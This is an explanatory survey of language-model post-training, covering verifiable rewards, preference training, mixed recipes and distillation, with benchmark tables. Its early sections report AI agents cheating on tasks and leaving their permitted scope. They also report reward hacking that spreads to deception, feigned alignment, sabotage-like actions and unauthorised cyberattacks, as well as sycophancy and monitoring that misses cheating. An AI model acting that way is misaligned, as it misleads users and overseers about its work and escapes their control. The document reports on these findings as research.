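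Newer models vary even more widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes the average rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, so models from the same company can differ greatly. Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with Thaman's because the tasks are different.

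The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated at least some of the time in hacking tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Cheating meant leaving the permitted scope of the task or doing something the rules expressly prohibited, and no prompt told the models to do it. A language model reviewed each run, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

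Learned reward models also have weaknesses. A person who reads an agent's whole record of actions could reject a run that passed its tests dishonestly, which isn't possible when only the result is scored. But reading long records takes time.

### Whether the habit spreads

A model that has learned to exploit one check might exploit others in the same way, or misbehave in unrelated ways. Thaman summarises a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic let a model learn reward hacking in coding environments like those the company uses for real training. In some tests, the model then behaved deceptively, pretended to share its developers' aims and took actions resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

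In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues studied a model they call Hacker-Opus. Before it learned reward hacking, the model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. They therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent security incidents. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

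Models that are equally able to find exploits can differ in how often they use them without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 kinds that were not in the training data. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

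Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was still empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

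Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Vaid measured the effect of what agents read, not of rewards that change a model's weights. Still, developers who train agents in teams may inadvertently reward behaviour that spread this way.

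Monitoring a model's written reasoning catches some cheating. Of the cheating runs whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% contained an explicit justification, usually presented as ordinary efficiency. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason openly about what the grader will reward, but considers such passages a poor systematic measure because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

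### Refusing harmful requests

In theory, training on mathematics should leave a model's refusals alone. For a request to which the reward doesn't apply, r is the same for every answer and cancels out of the optimal-policy formula, which leaves

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

A model that refused adversarial requests before training would refuse them just as often afterwards. Experiments with fairly small changes to the policy support this. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that RLVR improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks of such requests, and derived limits on how far safety can drift under a KL penalty.

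Real networks, however, use the same parameters for every request, so training can alter behaviour that the reward does not measure. For example, tool hallucination rose after training on GSM8K. Many recipes also drop the KL penalty, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. The Anthropic experiments suggest that a model that learns to exploit its checks may also become less safe in general, even if training on the same tasks without such exploits would have done no harm.

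The newest models can reason well and still refuse harmful requests reliably. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The models' developers also train them specifically for safety, so these figures don't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

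Preference training can also damage refusals, even when it is meant to teach a model to refuse. This happened in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment with pairs of similar refusals.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A final-answer check gives full marks to a correct result reached by a faulty method. On average, though, it still favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning succeeds more often. Let a be the success rate of sound solutions, b that of unsound ones and s the share of sound solutions among the samples. The mean reward is sa + (1 − s)b, so a sound solution beats the mean by

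$$(1-s)(a-b).$$

If half the solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 20% of the time, sound solutions score on average 0.35 above the mean and unsound ones 0.35 below it. For yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, the difference from the mean falls to 0.20. The advantage disappears when a faulty shortcut works as often as valid reasoning, as it might in a collection of very similar problems.

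*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this argument formally and tests it with a stricter form of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, the trained model it examined kept its lead over the base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary pass@k, trained models lost that lead. However, a language model judged the reasoning and may have missed errors. Comparisons could in principle reward each valid step, but only if the judge can recognise valid steps, and both people and AI judges often fail to.

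### Flattery and length in preference data

Some faults, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), come mainly from preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, and selecting outputs by a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

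In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said the update's changes, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Those users were rating replies to their own messages, so they had more reason to reward agreement than a hired annotator would.

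Another bias is towards length. Readers often take longer answers to be more thorough, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score those answers higher. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) ran RLHF with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. This casts doubt on both the reward models and the comparisons used to measure the improvement, since both may favour length.

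A verifier's reward does not reflect these preferences. If a user suggests that 60 has 14 divisors, agreeing earns 0 and a polite correction earns 1. Longer answers earn nothing extra, although the original GRPO formula can still favour long wrong ones. But ordinary training problems rarely include a user's mistaken opinion, so a model may get little practice in disagreeing. A verifier also doesn't help with questions such as whether a poem is good, where flattery is hardest to detect.

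Users complain about both sycophancy and reward hacking. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, mainly from developers' forums. A language model labelled 328 of them as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and users can notice sycophancy much more easily than a test that passed for the wrong reason.

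## Combining checked rewards with preference data in one model

Most developers want one model that solves problems correctly, writes well, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They therefore train it on both checked rewards and preference data, either in separate stages or in one run. Despite the name, the preference data in several well-known recipes does not come from people choosing between answers.

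### Where three pipelines got their labels

The term RLVR comes from the training recipe described in *Tulu 3* (2024). A language model judged Tulu 3's preference pairs, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) outlines the four stages of DeepSeek-R1's training. DeepSeek had trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and used it to seed the reasoning behaviour of the full run.

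| Model | Stage | Source of the labels or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers |
| | Preference tuning | AI judge |
| | RLVR | Verifier |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Worked examples of reasoning |
| | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Verifier |
| | Fine-tuning on selected samples | The model's own better answers |
| | Final reinforcement learning | Learned preference rewards for general requests |
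| Olmo 3 Think | Supervised fine-tuning | Answers by other models, partly filtered by programs |
| | DPO | The larger of two models always wins |
| | Reinforcement learning | Verifiers, and an AI judge for chat |

To build preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team took 200,000 prompts and had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answer to each and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one. No judge compared the answers, because the team assumed that the larger model did better. This is usually safe, since Qwen3-32B averages 83.2% on ten benchmarks and Qwen3-0.6B averages 35.1%. On an easy question such as the divisor problem, however, both answers may be right, and training on the pair then teaches the larger model's style.

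People contributed prompts to this stage but did not choose between responses. About 40,000 of the prompts came from real conversations in WildChat. Olmo 3 Instruct, a separate version that answers without long reasoning, also learned from pairs picked by an AI judge.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3

The pairs were useful even though the chosen answers were no longer good enough to imitate. A pair can still show which of two answers is better when neither is worth copying. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average from 70.3% to 64.5%, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the weaker ones, raised it to 72.9%. The team suspects that imitating the chosen answers hurt because the model had already learned from better examples.

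The last stage used about 105,000 prompts. Roughly 80% covered mathematics, code and explicit instructions, and programs checked the answers to these. The rest were chat requests, for which Qwen3-32B scored the answers between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer.

The team ran this stage with and without DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model to test whether DPO was worth keeping. The table shows the results in percent.

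| Training after fine-tuning | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Using both DPO and reinforcement learning gave the best average. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it, which contradicts the report's claim that it brings larger improvements after DPO. DPO gave the model a higher starting point, and the model kept most of that lead after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

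Training with checked rewards can also reverse gains from preference training. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.1% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 after fine-tuning, 78.6% after DPO, and 74.2% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team later continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, a harder test of explicit instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. But the AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1%, its level before DPO, even though a fifth of the training prompts were chat requests.

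### Mixing the two rewards or taking them in turn

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the order of training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, using the same checker and reward model as in their single-task runs. Figures are percentages, except Arena-Hard, which is scored out of 100.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
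|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the model's Math500 score by 12.4 points. Chat training after mathematics training erased the whole mathematics gain and left the score well below its starting point. Training on mathematics after chat kept most of that gain and also improved chat performance. Lanchantin and colleagues think chat improved because the chat tests include some mathematics and code. Training on both at once produced a model that scored within 1.4 points of the mathematics-only model on mathematics and slightly above the chat-only model on chat.

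For this model, mixing was the safest choice, and training in stages would have worked better with mathematics last. The chat scores are harder to compare because the chat-only run used 1,000 requests, whereas the run that added chat after mathematics used 100,000 and the mixed run used 50,000. The 78.8% may therefore reflect the additional chat data rather than the earlier mathematics training. The paper also states that the combined models beat the single-task models on all four tests, but the mathematics-only model scored highest on both mathematics tests.

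Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found no such loss. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts separately from the reward. The reward model was trained on human preferences and had no access to reference answers.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
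| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, with a verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 |

Training on chat alone improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. According to an error analysis, most of this gain came from better reasoning rather than better formatting, since only 1.8% of the base model's responses had badly formatted answers. Training with the verifier still did better on harder problems, averaging 14.3% over three years of AIME, compared with 11.7% for chat training. Gains in chat depended much more on the reward and the prompts, and kept growing as the team added chat prompts.

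The paper concludes that the order of training determines which gain the model keeps, but the effect appears weaker in its results, at least in mathematics. On 500 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost two points, so 83.2% and 80.4% are not clearly different.

Several differences could explain why chat training harmed one model's mathematics and helped the other's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been post-trained, while a base model still has a lot of untapped ability, and Qwen models have improved even with badly corrupted rewards. The second study also used a different reward model, which its researchers think may detect sound reasoning. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how a long chat stage would affect a finished reasoning model.

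Other developers have also moved towards mixing. When the Olmo team trained only on explicit instructions, IFEval scores rose and AlpacaEval scores fell, but a run on all domains kept both high. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the chipmaker's open models, reports that training on all its tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. NVIDIA still used separate stages for the larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training it first on checkable tasks, then on long software tasks and finally with RLHF.

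### Ranking answers by correctness first

If one answer has both a verifier's verdict and a quality score, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank the answers instead. Every answer that passes the verifier ranks above every answer that fails, and a process reward model orders the answers within each group. The answer with rank ρ among G samples gets the advantage

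$$A = 2-(\rho-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

In the divisor example, the three correct solutions get advantages of 2, 1.43 and 0.86, in order of their process scores, and the five wrong ones get 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The update therefore makes the wrong solution with the highest process score slightly more probable, whereas GRPO gives all five wrong solutions −0.77. At least one wrong solution gets a positive advantage whenever fewer than half of the solutions are correct. When more than half are correct, the lowest-ranked correct solutions get a negative advantage.

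G3PO also trains on groups that GRPO doesn't use. If all eight answers fail, the process reward model alone determines the update, and the failed answer it scores highest gets the full advantage of 2. This may help if the reward model can identify promising attempts, but otherwise it reinforces errors.

The team tested G3PO on models with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results, answering medical examination questions, and solving mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

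| Task | GRPO with verifier | Ranking by process score only | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in clinical trials | 57.7 | 54.7 | 59.5 |
| Medical questions | 62.7 | No usable result | 65.2 |
| Mathematics | 37.4 | 37.1 | 42.1 |

On the first task, an earlier method that checks individual steps did slightly better, at 60.8%, but it needs steps that a program can verify.

In mathematics, a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on correctness reached 39.5%, so part of the gain comes from having a second signal. Pronesti and colleagues credit the remaining 2.6 points to giving correctness strict priority. But by their analysis, any weight above 50% on correctness ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one if process scores lie between 0 and 1. Evenly spaced ranks are a more likely cause of the difference. The mathematics results also come from one run per method.

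The ranking reduces reward hacking but does not stop it. When the team trained for three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points. With an equally weighted sum of the two rewards, the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. However, G3PO depends more on the verifier, because a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects ranks below every accepted one, however good its reasoning.

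### A separate signal for each kind of requirement

A single request can combine a requirement that needs judgement with one that a program can check, as in "Reply in an encouraging tone and output valid JSON". *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains on the first kind with preferences and then on the second with GRPO.

Their preference pairs get their labels from the way language models construct them. One model answers the full instruction, which gives the chosen answer y⁺. It then answers three altered versions, in which the subjective requirements are half missing, entirely missing or reversed. These are the rejected answers. People helped to review the results. The loss extends DPO to several rejected answers at once:

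$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\beta h(y^{+})}}{e^{\beta h(y^{+})}+\sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\beta h(y_i^{-})}}.$$

With one rejected answer, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With three, the loss starts at log 4, about 1.386, because all four answers initially have equal weight.

In the second stage, the reward is the share of checkable requirements that an answer meets. The table shows, in percent, how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every requirement in a prompt.

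| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO on all requirements | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| RLVR on all requirements | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then RLVR, both on all requirements | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Most of the improvement over DPO comes from adding reinforcement learning, and separating the requirements adds another 2.5 to 3.1 points. Both tests consist of requirements that a program can check, so they barely measure tone or style. On CFBench, which also covers subjective requirements, the share of requirements met rose only from 80% to 82%. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. Each result comes from a single run.

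### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

Models trained with verifiers learn to write long reasoning before they answer, and preference training can make use of the same habit. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, had models reason before replying to ordinary requests, such as one for an essay outline. A reward model trained on human preferences then scored only the reply. If z is the reasoning and y the reply, the objective is

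$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,(z,y)\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The team trained a counterpart to each model in the same way but without the reasoning. With GRPO, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 45.6% to 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 42.0 to 50.4 on WildBench, another chat test. Across all 40 runs, which also used DPO and PPO, reasoning typically raised chat scores by 3 to 7 points. It didn't always improve knowledge, and the same Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 71.7% to 70.0%.

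Models trained to reason mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models trained this way. Long reasoning therefore seems useful outside mathematics, but a model has to be trained to use it there. AI judges scored the chat tests, so the gains may partly reflect the judges' biases.

### Specialist teachers for a single student

Mixing all tasks in one run becomes harder as their number grows. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each domain then contributes only a few samples to a batch, which limits what the model can learn about it. To address this, NVIDIA follows supervised fine-tuning with one RLVR run on all tasks, then trains more than ten specialist copies of the model, called teachers, for work such as software engineering, search and chat. Finally, the general model learns from all the teachers through multi-teacher on-policy distillation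 (MOPD).

The student writes an answer, and the relevant teacher computes how probable it would have made each token. The advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A token has an advantage of +0.69 if the teacher assigns it a probability of 60% and the student 30%, and −2.30 if the teacher assigns it 5% and the student 50%. This feedback is much more detailed than a verifier's single verdict on a whole answer, but it covers only answers that the student writes.

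The teachers need different labels. For software, the reward depends on hidden tests, and the team deletes later versions of the code from the working environment so that an agent can't look up the solution. Another teacher is rewarded for declining to answer when it is uncertain, because otherwise guessing would always be the better strategy.

The chat teacher goes through several rounds of RLHF. NVIDIA noticed that larger policies were increasingly able to exploit a weaker reward model, so it built a new one from Nemotron 3 Ultra. The new reward model reads two replies, reasons about them and scores both. It can also judge replies by a stated principle, which lets the developers correct a weakness in it without retraining.

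The table shows scores in percent at each stage, along with those of the relevant teacher.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | RLVR | Two rounds of distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| IFBench | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience, avoiding made-up answers | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

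The student overtook its teacher on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, but closed only 17% of the gap on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoning teacher had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student never saw. The student rarely writes such solutions itself, so the teacher has few chances to reward them, a limitation that RLVR shares.

Teachers with very different training are also hard to merge. Before distillation, the team briefly fine-tuned the student on examples from the teachers' training data. This raised the final score on BrowseComp, the web research test, from 33.0% to 44.4%, but added only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

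Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and says that DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models also use it. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes an open version with three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. A label on each prompt determines which teacher is used.

### Computing power and human work in late 2026

Reinforcement learning was once a small addition to a model's initial training. Lambert compares the two for three models, in millions of GPU-hours.

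| Model | Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 0.05 |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 |

GPU-hours overstate how much computation has shifted to reinforcement learning, because it spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. In the Olmo team's 32-billion-parameter run, 20 machines generated answers and 8 trained the model on them. The 8 training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for answers.

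The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing used for initial training fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share used for post-training rose from 5% to 55%. These are an outsider's estimates, and post-training includes more than RLVR.

Human comparisons still matter most where no program can check the result. In open research, models usually learn from these comparisons through a reward model, as in the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues and of Yin, Fu and colleagues. HelpSteer3-Preference shows that developers also pay experts to compare answers about science and code.

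Experts now build training tasks as well. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes separate training runs on five sets of tasks from the data company Surge AI. Training on the software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on single requests with complex requirements raised its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 8.3 points.

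Most contracts for preference data are private, so it is hard to tell how the leading laboratories divide their spending between such tasks and human comparisons. The computing figures are also incomplete. Thinking Machines reported how long Inkling 2 Small's initial training took but not how many GPUs it used, so the fourfold ratio is Lambert's estimate. NVIDIA publishes its recipe in detail, but it used internal tests to decide what to fix in the chat teacher, and some of the problems used to train the reasoning teacher came from a proprietary dataset.

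Lambert adds that it is unclear whether any laboratory still has a base model trained on almost no written reasoning. Developers now add reasoning examples to training well before reinforcement learning begins. Outsiders who don't know what those examples contained can't tell how much of a finished model's reasoning came from the rewards.
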